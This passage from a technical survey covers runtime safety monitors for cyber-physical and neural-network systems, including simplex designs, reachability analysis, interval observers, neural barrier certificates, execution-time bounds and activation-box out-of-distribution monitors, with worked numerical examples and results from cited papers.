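*Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* (Bak, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) tests the method on an inverted pendulum, a standard control problem with four variables. It reports that the region in which the complex controller could be used was 227 per cent larger than the ellipsoid, close to the best possible improvement of 247 per cent estimated by simulation. The absolute size of the gain is less clear, because the longer version of the paper, published under the same title in 2016, describes the region only as "over twice as large". That version also reports running the algorithm on ARM processors and small AVR microcontrollers, which it calls the first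 real-time demonstration of such a calculation on embedded hardware.

Checking a precomputed region still takes a short and predictable time. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes the same trade-off more than a decade after the pendulum experiments: online reachability lets the complex controller run more often but may miss deadlines on embedded computers, while precomputed sets are fast but too cautious.

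*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) shows the effect of too much caution. The complex controller was a path tracker trained by reinforcement learning, and the fallback was a simple steering rule with a small verified region. In one test, the monitor hardly needed to intervene, and the robot kept almost the full speed of the learned controller. In another, a dwell time of 12.45 seconds kept the fallback in control for long periods. Such a system is safe but may gain little from its learned controller.

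### Bounding the state of a system with a learned controller

The car's monitor could measure everything it needed, but often some variables have no sensor, and the monitor has to infer them from the others and a model of the system. An interval observer does this by running two copies of the model alongside the real system, one for the lower bounds and one for the upper bounds. *Run-Time Safety Monitoring of Neural-Network-Enabled Dynamical Systems* (Xiang, 2021) extended the method to systems that contain a neural network and tested it on adaptive cruise control.

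Suppose the state x changes at the rate

x′ = Ax + BΦ(x) + w

where Φ is the network, w is an uncertain input between w₁ and w₂, and B has no negative entries. The sensors measure y = Cx. The observer computes a lower bound l and an upper bound u from

l′ = Al + BΦ₁(l, u) + w₁ + L(y − Cl)
u′ = Au + BΦ₂(l, u) + w₂ + K(y − Cu).

The last term in each line corrects the bound using the difference between the measurement and the value the observer predicted. The gain matrices L and K determine the strength of this correction. The auxiliary networks Φ₁ and Φ₂ bound the output of Φ using the interval rule for network layers. Together they need about twice as many multiplications as the original network.

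*Observer-Based Safety Monitoring of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Networks* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives conditions under which l ≤ x ≤ u always holds. The initial state must lie between the initial bounds, and the matrices A − LC and A − KC must have no negative entries off the diagonal. These conditions are enough because when any component of x − l reaches zero, the remaining terms in its rate of change are all zero or positive, so it cannot become negative. The same argument works for u − x.

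Wang and colleagues point out that these conditions make the bounds correct but not necessarily useful, because the distance between them can grow without limit. Suppose each step multiplies the width of an interval by 1.1 and uncertain inputs add 0.1. A width of 1 then becomes about 234 after 50 steps. If a better choice of gains reduces the factor to 0.9, the width stays at 1. The designer therefore has to choose gains that satisfy the sign conditions and keep the width bounded, and such gains may not exist for some systems. Both papers turn the search for gains into optimisation problems that the designer solves before deployment.

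The equations above assume exact measurements. Lan (2023), in *Safety Monitoring and Alert for Neural Network-Enabled Control Systems*, added measurement noise and disturbances, and used the resulting interval to predict the state one step ahead. One step is rarely enough warning for a vehicle that needs four seconds to stop, but the interval can also serve as the starting box for online reachability, which can predict further ahead. Lan tested the observer only in simulation, as did Wang and colleagues, who leave correcting the network after an alarm to future work.

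### Checking a neural certificate only where it matters

For some systems, designers prove safety with a barrier function, which assigns a number B(x) to every state. It must satisfy three conditions:

- B(x) ≥ 0 for every initial state,
- B(x) < 0 for every unsafe state, and
- the rate of change of B is at least −α(B(x)) wherever B(x) ≥ 0. Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0.

The third condition lets B fall while it is well above zero, but not once it reaches zero. A system that starts with B ≥ 0 therefore never reaches an unsafe state.

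For the car, let B = gap − v²/10, where v is the speed. When the car brakes at exactly 5 m/s², the gap and v²/10 both shrink at the rate v, so B stays constant. Harder braking makes B rise. If the controller instead accelerates the car at 2 m/s², B falls at the rate 1.4v, which violates the third condition when B is zero. Whether a function is a valid certificate therefore depends on the controller.

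Researchers now often train a neural network to serve as B, and a verifier then has to check the conditions for every state. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, check them only on the region the system can reach soon. Their monitor needs a model of the system and limits on the control inputs, but not access to the controller's internals.

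The monitor observes the state once every ε seconds. Let h be the time that the fail-safe needs, such as the time to stop a vehicle. At each observation, the monitor computes a set that contains every state the system can reach within 2ε + h, and a verifier checks the certificate on that set. The soundness theorem has three assumptions: the set really contains all reachable states, the verifier is correct, and every check finishes in less than ε. If they hold, then

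the monitor accepts at time t ⟹ the certificate's conditions hold along the run until time t + h.

The check covers two extra periods because checking takes time. Suppose ε is 0.1 seconds and h is 5 seconds. A check that starts at time 0 covers the time up to 5.2 seconds and finishes before 0.1. The system relies on its result until the next one arrives, which may be just before 0.2. If the next result is an alarm, the earlier check still covers the following 5 seconds, which is the time the fail-safe needs.

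Henzinger and colleagues implemented the method for ReLU networks. The monitor first expands the reachable set step by step. If the set contains no unsafe state, the monitor accepts without examining the certificate. Otherwise, it searches between the current state and the unsafe one for a point where B = 0. In a small region around that point, each ReLU stays either on or off, so B is linear and the verifier only has to check linear inequalities. It then checks neighbouring regions, where one ReLU has switched, until it has covered the relevant part of the boundary.

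The test case was a simulated satellite approaching another, with six state variables and a control interval of 0.1 seconds. Verifying the complete certificate in advance took 50 seconds for a network with two layers of 8 neurons and 253 seconds for one with four such layers. For eight layers of 16 neurons, the verifier had produced no result after two hours. For sixteen layers, it found a violation in 6 seconds.

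The monitor never raised an alarm for the two networks that the verifier had proved valid. For the two larger networks, the number of alarms in 323 runs depended strongly on how far the monitor looked ahead.

| Lookahead | Alarms, 8 layers | Alarms, 16 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 5 | 5 |
| 8 s | 26 | 31 |
| 12 s | 63 | 68 |
| 16 s | 113 | 124 |
| 20 s | 164 | 181 |

An alarm means that the certificate fails somewhere in the predicted region, but the satellite would not necessarily have entered an unsafe state. The published results do not show how many of these runs would have reached one, so they cannot be used to work out how many alarms were false. The figures for the eight-layer network at 20 seconds are also incomplete. The paper reports 164 alarms and 142 accepted runs but does not account for the other 17 runs.

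The average time per check stayed below 16 milliseconds, well within the 100-millisecond control interval. But the theorem requires every check to finish in time, and a low average does not guarantee that. Henzinger and colleagues warn that a check can take much longer near the edge of the certified region, where there are more pieces of the boundary to examine. A late verdict would also do the most harm there.

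### Bounding the monitor's own running time

Measuring a program's running time can miss the slowest case, just as testing can. Modern processors make this worse because the time an instruction takes depends on what the processor did before. An instruction may take a few clock cycles if its data is already in the cache, a small fast memory, but many more if it isn't. Adding code to measure the time also changes the contents of the cache and therefore the result.

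Abstract interpretation can bound the worst-case execution time (WCET) instead. Heckmann and Ferdinand (2007), in *Verifying Safety-Critical Timing and Memory-Usage Properties of Embedded Software by Abstract Interpretation*, describe how aiT, a commercial tool from their company, does this:

1. It reconstructs the possible paths through the program from the compiled code.
2. It computes intervals for the values in the processor's registers, which also reveal some branches that can never run.
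3. It uses these intervals to limit the number of passes through simple loops.
4. It over-approximates the contents of the cache at each point and classifies memory accesses as hits or misses.
5. It does the same for the processor's pipeline, which works on several instructions at once, and so bounds the time of each piece of code.
6. It finds the slowest path through the program by integer linear programming.

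The result holds for all inputs, but only for the compiled program and processor that the tool analysed.

Such a tool cannot find a fixed number of loop passes in an algorithm that refines its answer until time runs out. *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design* (Lübke and Schupp, 2021) adapts an existing online reachability algorithm to solve this problem. A single factor sets both the precision and the maximum number of passes, so the monitor can use whatever precision fits into the remaining time. The paper's smallest proven bound on running time was 32.861 milliseconds on an Infineon XMC4500 microcontroller. That would fit well within the car's 0.2-second interval, although the bound applies to the paper's program and not to the car's. It would be far too long for a controller that runs 200 times a second, which leaves 5 milliseconds per cycle.

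For a monitor with a less predictable search, such as the one for neural certificates, a simple remedy is to limit the number of regions it may examine. If it reaches the limit without a verdict, it raises an alarm.

The prediction should also include the monitor's running time and any delays in the sensors and brakes, because the system keeps moving in the meantime. If these add up to 0.05 seconds in the braking example, the fallback cannot act until 0.25 seconds after the measurement, and the required gap increases from 47.82 to 49.29 m.

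If the monitor misses a whole cycle and the old command stays in force for 0.4 seconds, the car may need 53.73 m to stop, so a car that the monitor had correctly accepted with a true gap of 50 m could hit the wall. In *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance*, the guarantee holds only if both the monitor and the safety controller run in every control cycle. The original Simplex design protects against faults in the complex controller, but not against a crash of the computer that all three components share. A separate hardware timer can help by starting the fallback unless the monitor confirms in time that the current command is safe.

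### When the model is wrong

A reachable set can be wrong if the model used to compute it is wrong. Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 m/s². The car needs up to 76.94 m to stop, but the monitor still computes 47.82 m and accepts a measured gap of 60 m. In the worst case, the car hits the wall at about 10 m/s even though the monitor and the fallback both worked as designed.

As with the temperature readings, the monitor can detect some of these errors by checking each measurement against its assumptions. In the example, the true speed after 0.2 seconds is at most 20.9 m/s, so a reading above 21.4 m/s should raise an alarm. But this test gives no information about the brakes until the car uses them. The designer must either assume the worst road conditions, which causes more false alarms, or find another way to measure grip.

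The model also has to describe the software's timing correctly. A paper by Stanley Bak and Taylor Johnson, included in the Air Force Research Laboratory report *Formal Modeling, Monitoring, and Control of Emergence in Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018), compares three ways to model a controller that runs once per period. The controller can be modelled as reading the sensors and acting at exactly fixed times, as reading them at the start of a period and acting at the end, or as doing both at some unknown point within the period. Many real-time schedulers guarantee only that the task will finish within the period. With such a scheduler, a model with exactly fixed times would leave out some of the system's possible behaviour, so the computed set of reachable states would not be sound.

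### When the reachable set grows too large

Even with a correct model, the computed set of reachable states can be too large to be useful. In an example from Bak and Johnson's paper, a controller moves a point along a line to a target and updates its command 200 times a second. In simulation, the point settles at the target, but two established reachability tools, SpaceEx and Flow*, computed sets that kept growing because each update added a little over-approximation. A monitor that relied on such sets would eventually raise an alarm in every state. Bak and Johnson replaced the separate updates with one continuous motion plus a small uncertain input, chosen large enough to cover everything the original system could do.

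Boxes also grow when the system rotates, which is known as the wrapping effect. If a square turns by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it is about 1.41 times as wide. If an algorithm draws a new box after each such turn, the box is 16 times as wide as the original after one full rotation, although the real set is back where it started. Shorter time steps do not prevent this. Zonotopes avoid it because a rotated zonotope is still a zonotope, but they need more computation.

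Other road users cause a different problem, because their future motion really is uncertain. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), the monitor switches to the safety controller if the car's reachable set intersects an obstacle or another vehicle's reachable set. If the other vehicle can accelerate or brake at 5 m/s², its possible position spreads by 2.5 m in each direction after one second and by 40 m after four. With a long lookahead, the monitor would therefore raise an alarm in almost any traffic.

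Shortening the lookahead reduces these alarms, but it can make the monitor unsound. In the braking example, the car travels at most 21.5 m in one second. A monitor that checked only that second would raise no alarm for a wall 30 m away, even though the car may no longer be able to avoid it. The prediction has to continue until the fallback has finished or the system has reached a region already proved recoverable. If the monitor still raises too many alarms, it is better to reduce the uncertainty, for example with a more accurate sensor, a lower speed or a justified limit on what other vehicles will do.

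## Building a monitor from a network's recorded activations

An activation monitor uses a network's training data as its reference. It stores a summary of the activations that the network produced on those data and raises an alarm when a new input produces activations outside the summary. This method can be used for a network that detects pedestrians in camera images. Such a network doesn't provide the measured state or the description of unsafe states that a reachability monitor needs, and there is usually no correct answer to compare its output with while the car is driving.

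A network's confidence can be high for inputs that belong to none of its classes, so monitoring confidence is not a reliable substitute for monitoring activations. Most classifiers end with the softmax function, which turns the class scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and people often read these numbers as probabilities. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) trained a network on handwritten digits and then gave it 10,000 pictures of clothing. For about 4,000 of them, the network chose a digit with a softmax value of at least 0.95.

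### From training data to boxes

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, introduced the construction that most of the later box monitors build on. It has five steps:

1. Choose one or more layers to watch, usually close to the output.
2. Run the training data through the finished network and record the activations in those layers.
3. Keep only the recordings from inputs that the network classified correctly.
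4. For each class, divide the recorded activations into clusters of nearby points.
5. Draw the smallest box around each cluster.

At runtime, the network classifies the input as usual, and the monitor reads the activations f(x) in the watched layer. If the predicted class has the boxes B₁, …, Bₖ, then

the monitor accepts x if and only if f(x) ∈ B₁ ∪ … ∪ Bₖ.

The monitor does not check the boxes of other classes. If it covers several layers, it has separate boxes for each layer and accepts an input only if the input passes the check at every layer.

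The first step assumes that, near the output, inputs of the same class produce similar activations and inputs of different classes produce different ones. Henzinger and colleagues cite other work to support this but do not prove it. For the fourth step they use k-means, an algorithm that groups points around k centres. They increase k until another cluster would reduce the total squared distance to the centres by less than a fixed fraction. A smaller fraction gives more clusters and smaller boxes.

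A box for d neurons takes 2d numbers, however large the training set is. With 40 neurons, ten classes and five boxes per class, the monitor stores 4,000 numbers and needs at most 400 comparisons per input.

### An example with two neurons

Henzinger and colleagues illustrate the method with a network whose watched layer computes

h₁ = ReLU(−0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(0.3x₁ + 0.6x₂).

The training data consist of nine inputs from two classes, here called A and B. The network classifies all nine correctly.

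| Class | Input (x₁, x₂) | Activations (h₁, h₂) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.30, 0.45) |
| A | (0.5, 0.6) | (0.38, 0.51) |
| A | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.40, 0.48) |
| A | (0.2, 0.7) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| B | (0.7, 0.2) | (0.02, 0.33) |
| B | (0.6, 0.2) | (0.04, 0.30) |
| B | (0.7, 0.1) | (0, 0.27) |
| B | (0.8, 0.1) | (0, 0.30) |
| B | (0.9, 0.2) | (0, 0.39) |

With one cluster per class, the boxes are

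- A: [0.3, 0.52] × [0.45, 0.51]
- B: [0, 0.04] × [0.27, 0.39]

The new input (0.5, 0.4) produces the activations (0.22, 0.39). This point lies outside both boxes, so the monitor raises an alarm whichever class the network predicts.

The input (0.6, 0.54) produces (0.312, 0.504), which lies in the top left corner of A's box. No recorded point is near that corner. The box includes it only because one recorded point had a low h₁ and another had a high h₂. If the network predicts A, the monitor accepts the input, even if it belongs to a third class that was absent from the training data.

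Putting the point (0.30, 0.45) in its own cluster would remove this corner, but the cluster's box would then contain only that point. The monitor would therefore reject the input (0.5, 0.51), whose activations are (0.308, 0.456), even though this input differs from a training input by only 0.01.

Smaller boxes cannot prevent every miss. The input (1.4, −0.2) is far from all the training data, but it produces (0, 0.30), the same output as the training input (0.8, 0.1), because ReLU turns negative values of the first sum into zero. The later layers receive only these two numbers, so the network predicts B and the monitor accepts. The monitor would have to record the sums before ReLU to distinguish the two inputs. The first sum is −0.44 for the new input but lies between −0.08 and 0.04 for the training inputs of class B, so a box around those sums would exclude the new input.

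### Why over-approximation now causes misses

Program analysers such as Astrée compute boxes that contain every value the program can produce. An activation monitor's boxes look similar, but they are only guaranteed to contain the finite sample of activations used to build them, so other inputs may produce activations outside them.

A safety engineer would want a guarantee that the prediction is correct whenever the monitor accepts. This would require the boxes of each class to exclude the activations of every input that the network wrongly assigns to that class, and none of the five steps checks this. The monitor is therefore sound for the property "the activations lie in a recorded box of the predicted class" but not for "the prediction is correct".

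This reverses the effect of making a box larger:

| | Program analysis | Activation monitor |
|---|---|---|
| What the box has to contain | every value the program can produce | the activations recorded in training |
| Effect of a larger box | more false static warnings | fewer false alarms, more misses |
| Effect of a smaller box | fewer false static warnings, but unsound if a possible value is outside | more false alarms, fewer misses |

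Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, built a monitor that records only whether each neuron is on (above zero) or off. Each input gives a string of bits, and the monitor stores the strings it has seen for each class. To make it less strict, they also let it accept any string that differs from a stored one in a few bits. If 001 is the only stored string and one bit may differ, the monitor also accepts 101, 011 and 000.

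They tested this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and on stop signs from a German traffic sign dataset. The paper gives percentages, which correspond to the counts below for the 10,000 digit test images. The stop sign percentages fit a sample of 240 images.

| Images | Bits that may differ | Alarms | False alarms | Misclassified images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0 | 766 | 684 | 82 of 119 |
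| Digits | 1 | 201 | 157 | 44 of 119 |
| Digits | 2 | 60 | 41 | 19 of 119 |
| Stop signs | 0 | 79 | 71 | 8 |
| Stop signs | 1 | 36 | 29 | 7 |
| Stop signs | 2 | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| Stop signs | 3 | 11 | 5 | 6 |

For digits, accepting two different bits removed 94 per cent of the false alarms, but the number of misclassified images that the monitor accepted rose from 37 to 100. For stop signs, a similar change removed almost as large a share of the false alarms and lost only two detections. That is a much better trade-off, though the stop-sign result is based on about eight errors. An engineer cannot predict which case applies and has to measure the effect on labelled data.

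Cheng and colleagues argue that their monitor gives a "sure guarantee", which should make it easier to certify than a statistical method. The guarantee is only that an alarm always means the network produced a pattern unlike any it had produced on the recorded inputs of that class. The monitor can still raise an alarm on a correct prediction, as the 41 false alarms in the third row show, and it can accept a wrong one.

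### What the two propositions guarantee

Henzinger and colleagues state two propositions about their monitor. The first is that the monitor accepts every input used to build its boxes, which is true because each box contains all the points of its cluster. This proposition does not apply to training inputs that the network misclassified, because the third step discards them.

Even this guarantee assumes that the deployed network reproduces the recorded activations exactly. Every side of a box passes through a recorded point, so a processor that rounds differently can push that point outside the box. In their 2023 tutorial, Cheng and colleagues define the box with a small margin on each side, which prevents this if the margin is larger than the rounding error.

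The second proposition applies to boxes that have converged, meaning that no further input of a known class would enlarge them. The monitor then accepts every input that the network classifies correctly, so there are no false alarms, and any input that raises an alarm does not belong to the predicted class.

This proposition follows directly from its assumption, although it sounds much stronger than the first. If no correctly classified input can enlarge the boxes, every such input must already lie inside them. The proposition is therefore only as useful as the evidence that a particular monitor has converged, and no finite set of images can prove that it has.

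A short calculation shows how far from convergence a monitor may be. Suppose a class has one box built from n recordings, and a new input of that class comes from the same distribution. For a single neuron, the new value is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 values. It is therefore a new maximum with probability at most 1/(n + 1), and a new minimum with the same probability. Adding this up over d neurons gives

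probability of a false alarm ≤ 2d/(n + 1).

With 40 neurons and 6,000 recordings, roughly the number of training images per digit in MNIST, the limit is 1.3 per cent. With 84 neurons and 1,000 recordings, it is 17 per cent. The limit shrinks as the training set grows but never reaches zero. It applies only to a single box per class, and dividing that box into clusters leads to more alarms. Real rates may also be higher because the network was trained on the recorded images, so its activations on new ones can differ systematically. Building the boxes from correctly classified images that the network did not train on would avoid this bias.

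Henzinger and colleagues simulated convergence by enlarging the boxes to include the test images of the known classes and then testing the monitor on the same images. The false alarms disappeared, as the first proposition guarantees. This is not evidence that the boxes had converged, because other images of the same classes might still have fallen outside them. But the experiment was useful because it showed that the larger boxes detected almost as many novelties as before.

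### The experiments with withheld classes

In tests presented at a conference in 2020, Henzinger and colleagues used four image datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The first three have ten classes each, and the last has 43. The researchers trained each network on only some of the classes, built the monitor from the same training images, and tested it on images from all classes. For example, a network trained only on the digits 0 to 4 has to classify a 7 as one of those digits, and the monitor should reject the result. They repeated this with different numbers of training classes, starting at two.

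They compared the boxes with the on/off patterns and with a rule that rejects an input if its highest softmax value is below a threshold of 0.9 or 0.99. The softmax rule performed poorly when the network had been trained on only a few classes. The paper shows detection and false-alarm rates only as bar charts, which makes it easier to rank the methods than to compare them precisely.

Checking 10,000 digits took 2 seconds with boxes on four layers and 17 seconds with on/off patterns on one layer. Preparing the boxes took 159 seconds for clustering and 8 seconds for building them, while building the patterns took 48 seconds. Boxes are therefore slower to prepare but faster to use, which is usually a good trade-off for a monitor.

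The on/off monitor stores its patterns in a binary decision diagram, a graph that merges the common parts of many bit strings. The graph can become very large, and on a layer with 84 neurons it exceeded the computer's 8 gigabytes of memory. Cheng and colleagues put the practical limit at about 200 neurons and had watched only a quarter of the neurons in a layer of that size, choosing those with the most influence on the predicted class. Watching fewer neurons also makes the monitor less strict, because the unwatched ones can take any value.

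Monitoring more layers with boxes produced more alarms, and most of the extra alarms were correct. For digits, the last hidden layer alone was enough when the network had been trained on most of the classes. When it had been trained on only a few, combining layers detected more than any single layer did.

The traffic signs had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, too few for the boxes to cover the normal variation, so the researchers used fewer clusters and enlarged each box by 10 per cent. In the two-neuron example, the input (0.495, 0.5) is almost identical to a training input, but the monitor rejects it because its second activation is 0.4485 and A's box starts at 0.45. Enlarging the box by 10 per cent lowers that bound to 0.447, so the monitor accepts the input.

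In a separate test with five known and five withheld digits, an enlargement of 9 per cent was enough to remove all false alarms. The researchers found this value by looking at the test images, so a team using the method needs one set of labelled images to choose the enlargement and another to measure the result.

### Other shapes, and boxes for wrong predictions

Octagons fit the recorded activations more tightly than boxes, so they detect more unfamiliar inputs but also reject more familiar ones. For class A in the example, the recorded values of h₂ − h₁ lie between −0.04 and 0.15, and an octagon stores these bounds in addition to the box's. The point in the empty corner has a difference of 0.192, so the octagon rejects it, while the box accepts it.

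An octagon over d neurons needs up to 2d² bounds, which is 3,200 for 40 neurons, compared with 80 for a box. Henzinger and colleagues needed 121 seconds to check the 10,000 digits with octagons on one layer. Boxes on four layers took 2 seconds, detected more novelties and raised fewer false alarms. This suggests that watching more layers is a better use of computing time than using a more complicated shape, although it does not show that boxes are better than octagons on the same layer, since the number of layers differed.

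They also tried balls, which were too coarse because a ball has the same radius in every direction, while some neurons vary much more than others. The smallest ball around the four points of class A accepts values of h₂ from about 0.35 to 0.58, although the recorded values run only from 0.45 to 0.51.

Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, kept the boxes and looked for a better way to choose the clusters. They divide the single box around all recorded points into a grid and measure coverage, the fraction of cells that the cluster boxes touch. In their example with five points, two cluster boxes touch 7 of 25 cells, which gives a coverage of 0.28. A low value means the clustering has removed much of the empty space. The "resolution" in the title is the fineness of this grid. It helps an engineer see which clustering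 settings make a difference, but it does not change which inputs the monitor accepts.

They also use the recordings that the original method throws away. For each class, they draw a second set of boxes around the activations of inputs that the network wrongly assigned to it. The monitor accepts an input that lies only in a box of correct predictions, reports "uncertain" if it lies in boxes of both kinds, and rejects everything else. In one of their examples, the wrong predictions lie between two groups of correct ones:

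| Recorded predictions for class 1 | Box |
|---|---|
| correct, first group | [0.078, 0.222] × [0.062, 0.162] |
| wrong | [0.289, 0.389] × [0.281, 0.381] |
| correct, second group | [0.69, 0.79] × [0.61, 0.71] |

A single box around all the correct predictions would contain the wrong ones too, and the original monitor would accept them. The additional box changes the verdict to "uncertain". If the correct predictions have two separate boxes, as in the table, the monitor can reject the wrong ones.

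This works only for kinds of error that occur in the training data. The digit network in the tests was 99.76 per cent accurate on 60,000 training images, so the boxes for wrong predictions were built from only 144 errors, or about 14 per class.

Wu and colleagues built 480 monitors for this network, one for each combination of ten classes, four layers and twelve clustering settings. They tested them on 10,000 digits and 10,000 pictures of clothing. The monitors on the output layer raised very few false alarms but missed a very large number of the inputs they should have rejected. Using more clusters reduced the misses considerably for some digits and made no difference for others. The misses are discouraging because clothing looks nothing like a digit and should be easy to detect. The researchers concluded that most of their boxes were too coarse.

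The best layer also varied. For digits it was the output layer, and for a network trained on clothing it was usually the fourth from the end. Wu and colleagues found no rule that predicts the best layer, so a team has to test several.

| Summary | Storage for d neurons | Checking time | Reported detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| On/off patterns | a graph, for at most about 200 neurons | 17 s for 10,000 digits, one layer | 19 to 82 of 119 misclassified digits |
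| Boxes | 2d numbers per cluster | 2 s for 10,000 digits, four layers | better than octagons on one layer |
| Octagons | up to 2d² numbers per cluster | 121 s for 10,000 digits, one layer | worse than boxes on four layers |
| Balls | d + 1 numbers per cluster | not reported | too coarse to be effective |
| Boxes with a resolution | as for boxes, plus boxes for wrong predictions | 85 s for all 480 monitors | few false alarms, many misses |

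Boxes on several layers are the sensible starting point. They need the least computation of the options that worked at all, and an engineer can see which neuron caused an alarm and how far its value was outside its range.

### What later monitors kept

Later researchers mostly kept the idea of summarising activations by class and dropped the strict yes-or-no test. Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger (2021), in *Into the Unknown*, kept the clusters but measure how far a new point p lies from the centre c of the nearest one. They divide the difference for each neuron by the radius rᵢ of the cluster's box in that direction and take the largest result:

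distance = maxᵢ |pᵢ − cᵢ| / rᵢ

The monitor raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold, which starts at 1 for every class. After each alarm, a person supplies the correct label, and the system uses these labels to adjust the thresholds or to learn a new class. This approach suits a household robot whose owner can answer questions, but it would not help a car that has to react immediately.

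According to the tutorial by Cheng and colleagues, another group revived the on/off patterns in 2023 by storing them as plain arrays on a graphics processor, which compares a new pattern with all of them in parallel. This removes the memory problem of the decision diagrams. A different variant sets each neuron's normal range from its mean and standard deviation, and raises an alarm only when several neurons leave their ranges. The monitor is therefore no longer guaranteed to accept every recorded input. The tutorial also describes a single box, which one of its authors had proposed independently at about the same time to serve as an assumption in a formal proof about the rest of the network.

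Later work still distinguishes correct from wrong predictions. *Prophecy* (2025) describes a tool that extracts rules about activations at several layers for both kinds of prediction. At runtime, the tool counts how many rules of each kind an input satisfies and reports "uncertain" if there is a tie.

Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) revise the boxes most thoroughly, in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*. They still draw one box per cluster, but their monitor scores each input by either the number of bounds it violates or the total distance by which it violates them. In the two-neuron example, the near-identical input (0.495, 0.5) violates one bound of A's box by 0.0015. The input (0.5, 0.4) violates two, by 0.14 in total. The original monitor rejects both, whereas a threshold on the score can accept the first and reject the second.

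They replaced k-means with a clustering method that avoids elongated clusters, which leave much of a box empty. They also extended the boxes to convolutional layers, where each channel applies the same small filter at every position in the image. Since an object can appear anywhere, they summarize each channel across all positions by its smallest value, its largest value and the share of positions where it is active.

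Yahiaoui and colleagues tested the scores on OpenOOD, a public benchmark for detecting unfamiliar images. The percentages below give the probability that a random unfamiliar image scores higher than a random familiar one, so guessing would give 50%. The nearest-neighbour method compares each input with stored training activations rather than with boxes. The last column shows a version that averages the box scores over all classes, weighted by the network's softmax values.

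| Known images | Unfamiliar images | Nearest neighbours | Boxes | Boxes, averaged over classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | very different | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | similar | 90.6 | 90.7 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | very different | 82.4 | 88.0 | 88.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | similar | 80.2 | 77.5 | 80.0 |
| ImageNet-1K | very different | 90.2 | 91.8 | 95.1 |
| ImageNet-1K | similar | 71.1 | 75.5 | 78.6 |

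Boxes thus do about as well as a method that must store the training activations, and often better. Scoring the whole CIFAR-100 test added 0.8 seconds to the 4 seconds the network needed. It is still difficult to tell familiar images from similar unfamiliar ones. On ImageNet-1K, even the best box score ranks a familiar and an unfamiliar image in the wrong order in more than a fifth of all pairs.

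Monitoring more layers did not always help. On CIFAR-100, adding convolutional layers raised the score for images very different from the training data from 83.5 to 88.0, but lowered it for similar images from 79.6 to 77.5. Early layers respond to edges and textures, which similar images share with the training data.

A graded score also does not solve the problem of the box's empty corners. The input (0.6, 0.54) is within all the bounds of A's box, so its score for class A is 0, the same as for a recorded training input.

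## Combining an activation monitor with a formal proof

The layers up to the monitored one turn an image into activations, and the layers after it turn those activations into an output. Pushing sets of values through the earlier layers shows which new inputs the monitor is guaranteed to accept. Pushing the monitor's box through the later layers bounds the network's output for any input the monitor accepts. Both calculations happen before deployment, so at runtime the monitor still makes only two comparisons per neuron.

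### Allowing for small changes in the input

Enlarging every box by a fixed percentage reduces false alarms on slightly noisy images, but the engineer has to find the percentage by trial and error. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) calculates the enlargement from the size of the disturbance. The method replaces each training input with the set of all inputs that differ from it by at most ε in each value. It then propagates this set to the monitored layer and draws the box around all the resulting intervals.

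Suppose a monitored neuron computes 2a − b, there are two training inputs, and ε is 0.05. Changing a by ε moves the neuron's value by 0.1, and changing b by ε moves it by 0.05, so each recorded value becomes an interval that extends 0.15 to either side.

| Training input (a, b) | Recorded value | Interval for changes up to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.2) | 0.8 | [0.65, 0.95] |
| (0.6, 0.3) | 0.9 | [0.75, 1.05] |
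| Box | [0.8, 0.9] | [0.65, 1.05] |

The new input (0.47, 0.22) gives 0.72. The plain monitor rejects it, although it is very close to a training input, and the robust monitor accepts it. Cheng guarantees that if the robust monitor raises an alarm, no training input lies within ε of the new one. This guarantee holds for any data distribution because the propagation is sound.

The guarantee does not mean that the robust monitor raises an alarm for every input far from the training inputs. The input (0.8, 0.9) is far from both training inputs but gives 0.7, so the robust monitor accepts it, while the plain monitor would raise an alarm.

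Part of the enlargement may be unnecessary. Interval propagation lets each input value change independently, but a change in lighting tends to change neighbouring pixels together. If a and b always rise or fall by the same amount, 2a − b changes by at most 0.05, and [0.75, 0.95] would be enough. A zonotope with one shared unknown gives exactly this range. Cheng's implementation uses boxes, but the method also works with zonotopes.

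An engineer can also apply the disturbance at a later layer instead of at the input. The intervals then pass through fewer layers and stay narrower, but ε no longer measures a change in pixels, so it is harder to relate to camera noise.

For on/off patterns, the method stores a 1 if the whole interval is above the threshold, a 0 if none of it is, and "either" if it crosses the threshold. The pattern (1, either, either, 0) stands for four bit strings, and a decision diagram stores all four as the single condition that the first bit is 1 and the last is 0. The method is more selective than accepting any string that differs in a few bits, because only the bits that a small disturbance might flip can vary.

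Cheng tested the method on a laboratory race track with a network that computes waypoints from camera images. The best ordinary monitor raised false alarms on 0.62 per cent of images, and the robust version reduced this to 0.125 per cent. The test also included darkness, a construction site and ice on the track, which were all missing from the training data. Cheng reports that detection of these situations stayed "roughly the same" but gives no figures, so the size of any increase in misses is unknown. Some other monitors raised no false alarms but hardly ever raised any alarm.

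In their 2023 tutorial, Cheng and colleagues use 10 images a second as a realistic rate. At that rate, 0.125 per cent means one false alarm every 80 seconds on average. That is a fifth as often as before, but still too often for a car to brake hard each time.

### Proving a limit on the output

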